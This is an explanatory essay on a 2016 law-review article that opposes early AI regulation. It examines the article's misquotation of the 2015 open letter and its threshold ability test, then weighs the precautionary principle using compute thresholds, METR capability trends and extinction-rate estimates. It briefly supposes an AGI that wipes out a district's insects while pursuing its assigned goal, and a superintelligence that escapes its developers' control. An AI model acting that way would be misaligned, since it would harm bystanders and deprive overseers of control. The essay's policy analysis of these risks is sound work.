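# "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" (2016) and the argument over precautionary limits on AI

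## What is the article, and which side does it take?

In *Stifling artificial intelligence: Human perils* (2016), Gonenc Gurkaynak, Ilay Yilmaz and Gunes Haksever argue that governments should not yet regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They write that regulating the technology at the stage it had reached in 2016 "would be perverse", because rules based on fear could deprive humanity of a tool that it may one day need to survive. Their article is part of an old dispute over whether lawmakers should regulate a new technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, or wait until the harm is plain. The case for regulating early often rests on the precautionary principle, which holds that the possibility of serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it is harmful.

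The three authors want lawmakers to wait. They oppose what they call premature regulation, meaning rules made before anyone can identify AI's real disadvantages. They never discuss the precautionary principle by name and use the word "precautionary" only once, in their conclusion, where they reject precautionary measures but accept essential technical, safety and health standards of the kind that cars already have to meet.

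"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" (2016) warns that people endanger themselves by holding AI back, though the title could be misread as calling AI itself stifling and dangerous. One of the perils is economic, a lasting loss of welfare. Another is extinction. The paper supposes that a natural or man-made disaster may some day threaten the Earth, and that a society that had held AI back would lack the technology that might have saved it.

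Gurkaynak and Yilmaz were lawyers at ELIG Attorneys-at-Law in Istanbul. Haksever worked at IBM Turkey, and IBM built Deep Blue and Watson, which are among the article's examples. The article appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review*, a journal of technology law (volume 32, issue 5, pages 749–758). It is an essay in which the authors drew on films, futurists and blog posts as well as legal scholarship. They ran no experiment and collected no data.

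The essay has four parts. The introduction proposes a "threshold ability test" for deciding when regulation becomes justified. The second part sorts AI into three levels. The third, by far the longest, covers the public alarm about AI in 2015, some unsettled legal questions and the regulatory efforts then under way. The conclusion calls for research into safe goals for AI and warns against treating machines as if they had human motives.

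### Three levels of AI

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" takes its classification of AI from the blogger Tim Urban. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) performs well only in a specific area. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Siri, search engines, autopilots and online advertising software also count as ANI, and according to the article, humanity had not got beyond ANI by 2016.

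Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do every intellectual task a human can. To show how far off that was, the authors imagine asking Siri to review *2001: A Space Odyssey*. At best it would return links to reviews that people had written. The authors borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

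The classification matters to the argument because fears of extinction concern ASI, which did not exist, whereas any law passed in 2016 would have applied to the ANI of the day and to research towards AGI. "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" still treats AGI and ASI as real possibilities. It reports that most leading AI scientists thought AGI might come as early as 2030, and that most expected it to turn itself into ASI soon afterwards, but its own view is that there was still a long way to go.

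### The alarm of 2014 and 2015

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" opens with the board game Go, which has too many possible positions for a computer to win by calculating every move. In October 2015 AlphaGo, made by Google DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional player without a handicap. The article presents this as a sign that AI was beginning to overtake people at tasks that require strategy as well as calculation. It adds that AlphaGo had developed its strategies by playing millions of games against itself, which frightened people who already feared AI.

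Some of those people were famous. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview for the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The following month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, sided with Musk in an online question session, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. But Gates expected machines to do many jobs usefully for a few decades before their intelligence became a concern. Only Musk mentioned regulation in these remarks.

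### The open letter of January 2015

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" directs its sharpest criticism at an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute announced the letter on 11 January 2015, in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), soon after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. So did the three founders of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, and researchers from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM.

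In the Future of Life Institute's short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommend more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They ask for no law, limit or delay. The research agenda attached to the letter does include legal questions. In a later version of that agenda, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pose research questions about who should be liable for accidents with self-driving cars, whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and which policies are worth studying. Their criteria for judging a policy include its "ability to avoid stifling desirable technology development", which is the worry in the article's title.

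Gurkaynak and colleagues give a different account, in which the institute urged research on keeping AI "within the walls of human benefit, including premature regulation". They quote three phrases as the institute's own. The table compares those phrases with the institute's texts and with a hostile opinion piece that *Wired* published the same month, Ormandy's *Google and Elon Musk to Decide What Is Good for Humanity* (2015).

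| Phrase in the article | Closest wording in the letter or research agenda | Wording in the opinion piece |
|---|---|---|
| "AI systems must do what we want them to do" | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | Identical to the phrase in the article |
| "We should identify research directions that can maximize societal benefits" | "research directions that can help maximize the societal benefit of AI" | "Identify research directions that can maximize societal benefits" |
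| "AI super-intelligence will not act with human wishes and will threaten humanity" | No such statement; the agenda quotes a concern that "we could one day lose control", followed by "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" | "AI super-intelligence will not act with human wishes and will threaten the humanity" |

The line about AI doing "what we want" is accurate except for a missing word. The line about societal benefits presents a description of the attached agenda as a demand. The prediction about superintelligence is a real distortion. Russell and colleagues were quoting a Stanford study of AI's long-term effects, in which loss of control is a possibility to investigate, and the next part of the quotation is a question about whether it could happen at all. The signatories had not said that ASI will "definitely" work against human welfare, but Gurkaynak and his co-authors attribute this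 statement to them and attack it as "an unexpectedly ignorant claim".

The wording almost certainly came from Ormandy, an entrepreneur who was developing wearable personal assistants. The article cites his piece elsewhere, for a jibe about AI researchers being the children of Descartes. It also repeats his complaint about the word "we" (who gets to decide what is good for humanity?). Gurkaynak and colleagues write that many of the signatories represented the US government, a mistake that probably came from Ormandy too. He had written of government regulators and mentioned a "Presidential Panel" on AI, but that panel belonged to the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Ormandy was an odd ally for them, because he thought that AI "simply does not work" and that neuroscience deserved the support instead, while they thought AI might save the species.

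*Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils* also gets the order of events wrong. It says Musk's call for oversight set off "The Great AI Panic of 2015", which eventually led to the letter. It cites Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) for the phrase, but there it refers to press coverage that followed the letter. The magazine's writer found the letter "remarkably even-handed" and blamed journalists for the frightening headlines. He also reported that the institute had planned the Puerto Rico conference at least six months in advance, before Musk's remarks. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told him it was meant to calm the hysteria.

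Linking the institute with fears of ASI still had some basis. When Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, Popular Science added a note conceding that the piece had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. Although the text was measured, some of the people who signed it were plainly alarmed.

The case against early regulation could be right even if the article misquotes the letter, but misquoting it makes the article's account of its opponents less accurate. The conclusion describes the letter as a plea for "friendly AI", which the authors also want. The article also recommends research into models of AI risk and into safe goals for AI systems, which would have fitted easily into the institute's agenda.

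### Passages that seem to favour regulation

Two passages in "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" could lead a hasty reader to think it supports precautionary limits. One opens the subsection "Regulate and dominate?" with the statement that "regulatory oversight and governmental intervention is a need" in the development of AI. A footnote credits this to Musk, who was more tentative in the words Live Science quotes. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, perhaps national and international. The article then attacks the view, calling it "very naïve" to suppose that anyone can regulate AI policies while AI is in its infancy, so quoting the opening statement without the footnote reverses the article's position.

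The other passage is the authors' own warning that science fiction may become reality if humanity fails to set adequate safeguards for ANI. They may have meant AGI, since the next sentence mentions an "AGI Sputnik moment" and the narrow systems they describe are thermostats and search engines. Either way, the warning directly follows a statement that it is "very early" to think about regulating AI and that the law should encourage ANI rather than restrict it.

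The two positions are compatible because the authors' safeguards mainly concern design. The heading of the article's third part offers a choice between protecting human dominance "through regulation" and "setting tailored goals", and the authors prefer the goals. They reason that a machine will pursue whatever goal its programmers give it, and that the danger lies in how it does so. They imagine an AGI that is assigned to protect a pine plantation from alien spores and wipes out every flying insect in the area. Their remedy is for researchers to learn to choose safer goals, and they think the state can help with "regulations that support AGI research". They do not explain who would make a careless developer adopt such goals.

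### Liability, copyright and RoboLaw

Gurkaynak and colleagues oppose early restrictions on AI, but they do not oppose all AI law. They recall that industrialisation produced labour law and expect AI to force a similar rethinking. On liability, they think it unfair to make developers pay for harm caused by an AI system if they never imagined their components would be used in one. The system itself cannot pay because the law does not recognise it as a person. They add that a conscious AI "should naturally be liable", but leave open whether it should have legal personhood.

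Copyright raises a similar problem. "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" reads the Berne Convention of 1886 as requiring a human author. It mentions the American lawsuit over a macaque's photograph of itself, in which the court refused the animal a copyright, and then asks about images from Google's DeepDream and verse from Ray Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet. British and Irish law give the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements for creating it. The article objects that this rule overlooks an AI that develops creative abilities of its own.

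"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" approves of laws that remove obstacles to the technology. Nevada authorised self-driving cars in 2011, and Tennessee later stopped local governments from banning them, a statute the article calls "refreshing". The article is less enthusiastic about California's requirement that a test driver sit in each of Google's cars.

The longest legal summary in "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" concerns RoboLaw, a research project on the regulation of robots that began in March 2012 with almost €1.5 million from the European Union, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. The researchers examined safety rules, liability, intellectual property, privacy and the capacity to make contracts. They recommended a balanced approach to liability, because heavy liability may make robots safer and more acceptable to the public but may also slow their development.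 The article repeats this advice with approval. But the law described in the *Final Report Summary*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, has fewer gaps than the article suggests. Courts could already hold makers, owners or users responsible for harm they should have foreseen, and in some cases even when they were not at fault. The hard part was proving what had caused the damage.

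The article also leaves out how RoboLaw began. According to CORDIS, robotics researchers and manufacturers asked for a legal framework because they could not judge their own risks and duties without one. Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) rejects both the claim that regulation would stifle robotics and the claim that robots need new rules to contain them, arguing that existing law covers a robot from the moment it exists. If that is right, developers are still subject to older rules when a government passes no AI law, and they may have to wait for a lawsuit to find out what those rules require.

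## How does the argument against early regulation work, and does it hold?

Gurkaynak and his co-authors never set their argument out in order. Its parts lie scattered across the introduction, the long third part and the conclusion. Together they run roughly as follows:

1. Early rules would cost society a great deal of welfare.
2. Nobody can forecast what an ASI would want or do, so nobody can write rules to guard against it.
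3. Lawmakers cannot regulate what they cannot define, and nobody has an adequate definition of AI.
4. Humanity may die out from other causes unless AI saves it, so holding AI back is itself an extinction risk.

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" concludes that governments should not restrict AI until it meets the paper's threshold ability test, and should encourage research in the meantime. The welfare and extinction premises concern what would be lost by regulating early. The other two, if they held, would make early regulation futile regardless of the losses.

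### The welfare that early rules would cost

Gurkaynak and colleagues borrow the idea of creative destruction from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that economies advance as new products and firms drive out old ones. They warn that regulators who act too soon would do "irreparable harm in total welfare of human societies". They write that scientists have calculated AI's welfare benefits, but they cite no such calculation and give no figure for what any particular rule would cost.

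Restrictions plausibly do some harm, and the people who would have gained from a delayed invention seldom know what they missed. But "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" needs more support for its claim that the loss is "irreparable". A legislature can repeal a bad rule, and the benefits then arrive late, though too late for anyone who died waiting. For the loss to be permanent, the rule would have to outlast the fears behind it or end a line of research for good, and the paper argues for neither. It describes labour law as a "humanitarian minimum standard" that followed industrialisation, without suggesting that it ended creative destruction. It also repeats RoboLaw's point that heavy liability might make the public readier to accept robots, in which case a rule could increase the welfare that people get from the technology.

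The welfare premise is also hard to reconcile with the paper's low opinion of the AI of 2016. "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" calls most of it "our own intelligence re-formatted and re-cycled". If that was all it amounted to, restricting it would have done little immediate harm. The great loss must lie in systems that research had yet to produce, so the premise depends on a forecast.

### The chimpanzee and the onion

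"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" expresses little faith in forecasts. It cites a 1976 book, *The World in 2010*, whose predictions would have had people living on three planets by now. It argues that predicting ASI is even harder, because people are no better able to guess what an ASI will want than a chimpanzee is to guess why a person crushes an onion to remove the skin. The paper therefore calls writing rules to stop an ASI from destroying humanity "a hopeless endeavour". Its conclusion compares people who propose premature regulation to a chimpanzee that mistakes the crushing for aggression and might attack.

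But a chimpanzee that cannot read human motives has no more reason to trust humans than to fear them, and whether it should keep its distance depends on what it could lose. It also knows far less about humans than a developer knows about AI, because chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas Gurkaynak and colleagues expect an AI to pursue the goals its programmers give it. In their pine plantation example, they usefully predict a type of accident without guessing about the machine's inner life.

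"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" makes forecasts elsewhere. It reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, will arrive around 2045, and supports his credibility by saying that 86% of his predictions for 2009 came true. (The numbers it gives, 129 out of 147, make 88%.) Its hope that AI will one day rescue humanity is also a forecast, and nobody can count on that rescue if nobody can predict what an artificial superintelligence will do.

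A detailed code of conduct for ASI written in 2016 would have been guesswork, which is a good reason to reject one. But the 2015 open letter did not ask for such a code or any other law.

### Can lawmakers regulate what they cannot define?

The lawyers who wrote "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" want a "timeless and robust definition" of AI before anyone regulates it. They blame the difficulty of defining AI on the word "intelligence", which raises questions about consciousness and free will. They recall that in 2014 the Russian technology billionaire Dmitry Volkov gathered leading philosophers on a yacht to make progress on consciousness. The philosophers did not agree, and one of them, David Chalmers, thought agreement unlikely within a century.

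Legislators have since avoided this problem by using measurable criteria that don't require a theory of consciousness. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

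Compute is a crude guide to danger. Developers learn to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models, and it may catch harmless ones. The drafters of both laws anticipated this. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble and available on the AI Act Service Desk, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding direct tests of capability. The Act requires the European Commission to make such changes when necessary, and the Commission can also put a model in the category on other grounds. Developers can get a model out of the category by showing that it lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers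 concede that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks later and may then need further legislation.

A law can work with a definition that is neither timeless nor especially robust, as long as someone keeps correcting it. The premise about definitions therefore fails as stated. If it held, it would also defeat the paper's own programme, since a government passing "regulations that support AGI research" would have to decide which research qualified.

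### Extinction from other causes

Much of the article's urgency comes from its premise about extinction. The authors note that over 90% of all species have died out and expect humanity to follow unless it can escape evolution. They grant that restrictions might save people from "evil robots", but argue that the same restrictions might leave people without the technology to survive a natural threat.

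Researchers can estimate the natural risk of human extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If a species faces a constant yearly extinction rate μ, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. If the record goes back to the origin of the genus *Homo*, some 2 million years ago, the true rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

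One objection is that only a surviving species can make this estimate, which might make its past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. In the simplest, correcting for this bias raised the near-certain limit by a factor of only about 1.2. They could produce a severe bias only by assuming that a species almost never develops science early in its history, which they found implausible.

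Over a ten-year delay to AI, the yearly limits grow about tenfold:

| Evidence and confidence | Natural extinction risk per year | Natural extinction risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, near certainty | below 1 in 14,000 | below about 1 in 1,400 |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, modest confidence | below 1 in 87,000 | below about 1 in 8,700 |
| 2 million years of *Homo*, modest confidence | below 1 in 870,000 | below about 1 in 87,000 |

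Even these limits overstate the harm from the delay, because the delay matters only if a disaster strikes that AI would otherwise have been ready to prevent and that people could not have prevented by other means. If safety work during those ten years lowered the chance of extinction through AI by 1 in 1,000, that reduction alone would exceed the whole natural risk, even at 1 in 1,400.

The argument in "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" is stronger over a much longer period. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about a two-in-three chance of extinction over 100,000 years, so a civilisation that gave up AI permanently might lose something it would eventually need. This is a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but hardly a reason to oppose a ten-year delay.

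The "human-related" threats that Gurkaynak and colleagues also mention are harder to dismiss. The limits in the table do not cover nuclear war or biological weapons, which early humans never faced, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest natural limit. An AI that helped to prevent such wars could be very valuable, so delaying it could do great harm. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also name AGI among the technologies that may bring new risks of this kind. AI could therefore increase or reduce the total risk when human-made dangers are included, and Gurkaynak and colleagues offer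 no help in judging which is more likely.

### The threshold ability test

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" does not argue that governments should wait forever to regulate AI, so it needs a test for when they should act. Under its threshold ability test, they should act when AI "could really bring about" concrete harms that "might" offset the benefits it has already shown. The paper describes this test in only a few sentences in the introduction.

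The wording is looser than the rest of the article suggests. "Could" and "might" require only possible harm, so a nervous regulator could declare the test met quite early. "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" then describes the benchmark differently, as the point when AI becomes "a competitor with the human mind". The two standards can differ, because a narrow system that ran a power grid badly could do enormous damage without competing with the human mind in any general way.

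It is also more useful to ask whether a particular rule would prevent more harm than it caused. Weighing all of AI's harms against all of its benefits before making any rule is odd, because governments required working brakes without waiting for cars to do more harm than good. "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" itself approves of safety standards for cars.

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" proposes a test that would be hard to apply. It gives no unit for comparing harm with welfare, names nobody to make the comparison, and leaves no time for a legislature to act once the test is met. The EU's rules on large models do better on all three points. Regulators count operations, and the Commission decides doubtful cases with advice from a scientific panel. A developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Developers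 can often know beforehand because they have to plan a training run and allocate computing power in advance, as the drafters note in *Recital 112* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). But this gives notice only under a law already in force, and a government without such a law also has to allow time to pass one.

### The bottle and the statute book

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" itself gives an example that makes that time look very important, taken from the physicist Albert Bartlett. Someone puts one bacterium in a bottle at 11:00, the number of bacteria doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59. At 11:55, it is 1/32 full, or about 3%, and Bartlett asks how many of his listeners would see a problem at that point. The paper also cites the human genome project, which had completed 1% of its work after seven of its fifteen years.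 Critics expected it to need 700 years, but the scientists finished seven years later. Getting from 1% to 100% takes between six and seven doublings, so the completed share must have doubled about once a year.

Gurkaynak and colleagues conclude that because people expect progress to follow a straight line, they are likely to "fail to notice the arrival of ASIs" until it has happened. This is hard to reconcile with advice to wait for a visible threshold. If the bacteria need six minutes to pass a law against overcrowding before the bottle fills at noon, they must start by 11:54, when it is still more than 98% empty. By the paper's reasoning, that would be too early.

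One can do the same calculation for AI with some rough assumptions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months and that a law takes 24 months to draft and pass. Time horizons would then double about 6.7 times (24/3.6) before the law passed, growing about 100-fold. Lawmakers who wanted a law in place before models could handle 100-hour tasks would therefore have to start drafting it when models could handle tasks of about one hour.

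This is only an illustration, since time horizon is one measure of capability. It comes mainly from software tasks and differs greatly between fields, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Estimates for individual models are also rough. METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The trend looks steadier than these estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error of up to 10% in either direction in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the starting point between 1/67 and 1/170 of the threshold.

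Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A hundredfold rise in time horizon therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of progress, let alone danger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If he is right about the growth, lawmakers have more time than the sum suggests.

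Lawmakers would have to start well before AI met the test in "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" even if AI improved more slowly or legislation passed more quickly. If capability doubles every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues reported for the years since 2019, and legislation takes 24 months, drafting has to begin at about one eleventh of the threshold. Some legislatures are quicker. SB 53 began its passage on 7 January 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the governor signed it on 29 September. At that speed, and with the faster doubling, lawmakers could wait until capability reached about a fifth of the threshold.

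The best defense of "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" is that it does not ask governments to sit idle. It calls for research on "models of AI risks and AI growth trajectories". Lawmakers could use a good growth curve to decide when to begin drafting and good risk models to decide what to draft. On this reading, the threshold ability test is a plan for finding the right moment to act, and the paper does call it a "study".

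Using this reply, however, would mean giving up some of the paper's other claims. A growth trajectory is a forecast, and drafting rules ahead of the threshold means thinking about regulation when "Stifling Artificial Intelligence" says it is "very early to begin thinking" about it. The recommendation comes from *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which was written to make the case for taking AI risks seriously. Researchers would also need information that only developers have. California's lawmakers justified the reporting duties in SB 53 by saying they would let the government monitor dangerous capabilities and respond if they emerged. A reporting duty is an early rule that supplies the kind of knowledge the paper recommends gathering, and it is unclear whether it would be premature by the paper's standard.

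### What the authors would allow

Gurkaynak and his co-authors want work on safe goals, as well as rules that promote AGI research. They do not say whether these rules would provide funding, legal exemptions or something else. The work on goals is sensible, but promoting AGI research in general could bring powerful systems closer as well as make them safer.

"Stifling Artificial Intelligence" makes its last concession while discussing Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who wrote about law and the internet. Drawing on his work, the paper predicts that regulators will first try to govern AI through its software code, where courts cannot easily review what regulators do, and will then add narrowly tailored rules. It says such rules might hinder AI unless they consist solely of "technical, safety and health standards that are essential and not precautionary measures", and it gives the automotive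 sector as its model.

The distinction between essential and precautionary rules works fairly well for cars. A crash standard is precautionary in a sense, because it applies to a new model before that model has hurt anyone, but engineers know from long experience how cars injure people. One could therefore call a standard essential if it addresses a kind of harm that has already occurred, and precautionary if the harm is still conjecture. By that definition, many rules for ANI would count as essential, because ANI is in use and there is a record of its failures.

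The line between precautionary and essential rules is much harder to draw for AGI. Suppose a rule required the plantation's owners to test their AGI for destructive side effects before switching it on. The rule looks precautionary because no machine has yet wiped out a district's insects to protect its trees. But "Stifling Artificial Intelligence: Human Perils" says that such an accident should surprise nobody and calls for research into preventing it, which makes the rule look essential. The distinction doesn't help with extinction, because a rule that had to wait for the harm to occur would come too late.

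## What is the precautionary case, and how have legal writers used the article?

Lawmakers who want to prevent a harm that can happen only once have to act without proof, and the precautionary principle gives them a reason to do so. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

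This is a weak version of the principle. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still decide that a measure costs too much. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry on the activity. It does not require the damage to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective.

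Even the weak version conflicts with part of the article. Gurkaynak and colleagues oppose rules against a hostile ASI because nobody can predict what an ASI will want, which looks like the appeal to uncertainty that Principle 15 rules out. They could reply that such rules would not work and therefore would not be cost-effective. Their argument about lost welfare is unaffected, since Principle 15 lets governments consider costs.

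The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, defended a version limited to catastrophes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He thought regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes even when these are unlikely. He argued that people tend to neglect small chances of enormous losses, and that politicians put off spending on benefits that will arrive long after they have left office. He also thought there was sometimes a case for guarding against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate its probability.

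### Why apply it to AI?

Human extinction is an extreme case of irreversible harm. Sunstein's treatment of such harm borrows from finance, where an investor may pay for an option, a right to buy something later, so that they can decide when they know more. Similarly, a society that delays a dangerous technology gives up some of its benefits to keep a choice open. It can still build an ASI after the delay, but if it builds one that escapes its developers' control, it may be unable to undo that decision.

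Much of the law works after the fact. For example, when a court makes a careless manufacturer pay for harm, other manufacturers take more care. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubted that this would be enough for AI. He thought a legal response after the event might be ineffective, especially for catastrophic risks, because designers may not foresee what an autonomous system will do and its operators may not be able to control it. Lawsuits would also be no remedy for extinction, because no one would be left to bring them.

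Scherer saw nearly as many difficulties with rules made in advance. AI research needed little physical infrastructure, so a developer could do it discreetly, and dozens of people in different countries could contribute to one project. Separate teams might design the components without consciously coordinating, and outsiders might then be unable to spot a dangerous feature in the finished system. He still thought effective regulation was possible, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the work. That reason is stronger now for frontier models, because training them takes data centres that are hard to hide, but it is weaker for models somewhat behind the frontier, which smaller groups can afford to train.

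Legislation is also slow. If AI improves anywhere near as fast as METR's measurements suggest, a legislature that waits for visible harm may pass a law for systems that are several generations out of date.

The precautionary case can rest on concerns other than extinction. Brownsword (2017), in *From erewhon to alphaGo*, asked whether regulators should take a precautionary approach to smart machines for the sake of human dignity. (In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, people have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken by them.) Brownsword began with the conditions that human social life depends on, including respect for dignity, and then considered digital assistants, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. Narrow systems could damage these conditions, so the concern applies even if ASI is a long way off.

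### Sunstein's objection, and the article's version of it

Sunstein objected to the strong versions because restrictions carry risks of their own, an argument he set out at length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is thoroughly tested protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die without it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step that might do serious harm forbids the restriction as well as the activity, and so gives no guidance. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice some dangers more than others, especially those that come vividly to mind.

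Gurkaynak and colleagues make a form of Sunstein's objection, though they do not cite him. They say that our survival instinct may lead us to remove a potential threat too early and "in so doing cause our own extinction". They also explain the fear in a similar way, observing that when people hear of AI they think first of Hollywood films such as *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

The objection works well against the Wingspread Statement, but it shows only that holding AI back and pressing on with it both have dangers, not that holding it back is more dangerous. The article's argument is also precautionary. It starts from a disaster that nobody has shown to be coming, assumes that only AI could avert it, and concludes that society should press on with AI now. A reader who rejects worst-case reasoning about killer robots should be equally wary of worst-case reasoning about asteroids.

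The version of the precautionary principle limited to catastrophes can answer Sunstein's objection because it weighs the dangers on both sides. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of extinction through AI by *a* and raises the chance of extinction from other causes by *b*. Considering only extinction, the restriction is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *b*. For a ten-year delay, counting only natural disasters, *b* is almost certainly below 1 in 1,400, a limit inferred from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. Including nuclear war and engineered diseases could make *b* much larger, and nobody has a reliable figure for *a*, so people who agree on the principle can still disagree about the restriction.

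Regulators who weigh both sides also have to decide which dangers to count, because anyone with enough imagination can describe a catastrophe and they could never weigh them all. They need some evidence that a danger is real before they count it. For AI, that evidence would include experiments in which systems pursue their goals in harmful ways, as the plantation AGI does in the article. The rescue imagined in the article needs evidence too, and the article gives none.

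### Certificates and permissions

Gurkaynak and colleagues list Scherer's paper in their references. Their discussion of liability opens with a sentence that closely follows one of his, but they do not cite him there. They also do not discuss his proposal, although it falls between the two options they consider.

Scherer wanted an Artificial Intelligence Development Act to set up a new agency that would certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had not been careless. The legislature would set the guiding principles because it is elected, the agency would work out the details because it can employ specialists, and the courts would decide who was responsible after an accident.

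The scheme allows a company to sell an uncertified system. If the makers of the plantation AGI skipped certification, they would have to pay for the harm it caused. That liability gives careless developers a reason to adopt safe goals, which the article's own programme does not. Like the article, Scherer accepted that experts had no agreed definition of AI and that the difficulty lay in the word "intelligence", but he treated this as a problem for regulators to work on. His scheme is weakest against the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, let alone for extinction. For risks of that size, the agency would need the power to refuse permission.

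The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, published a paper much closer to the article's position. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell, 2017) contrasts the precautionary principle with what it calls permissionless innovation, under which people may try out new technologies by default unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. This test is harder to meet than the article's loosely worded threshold ability test.

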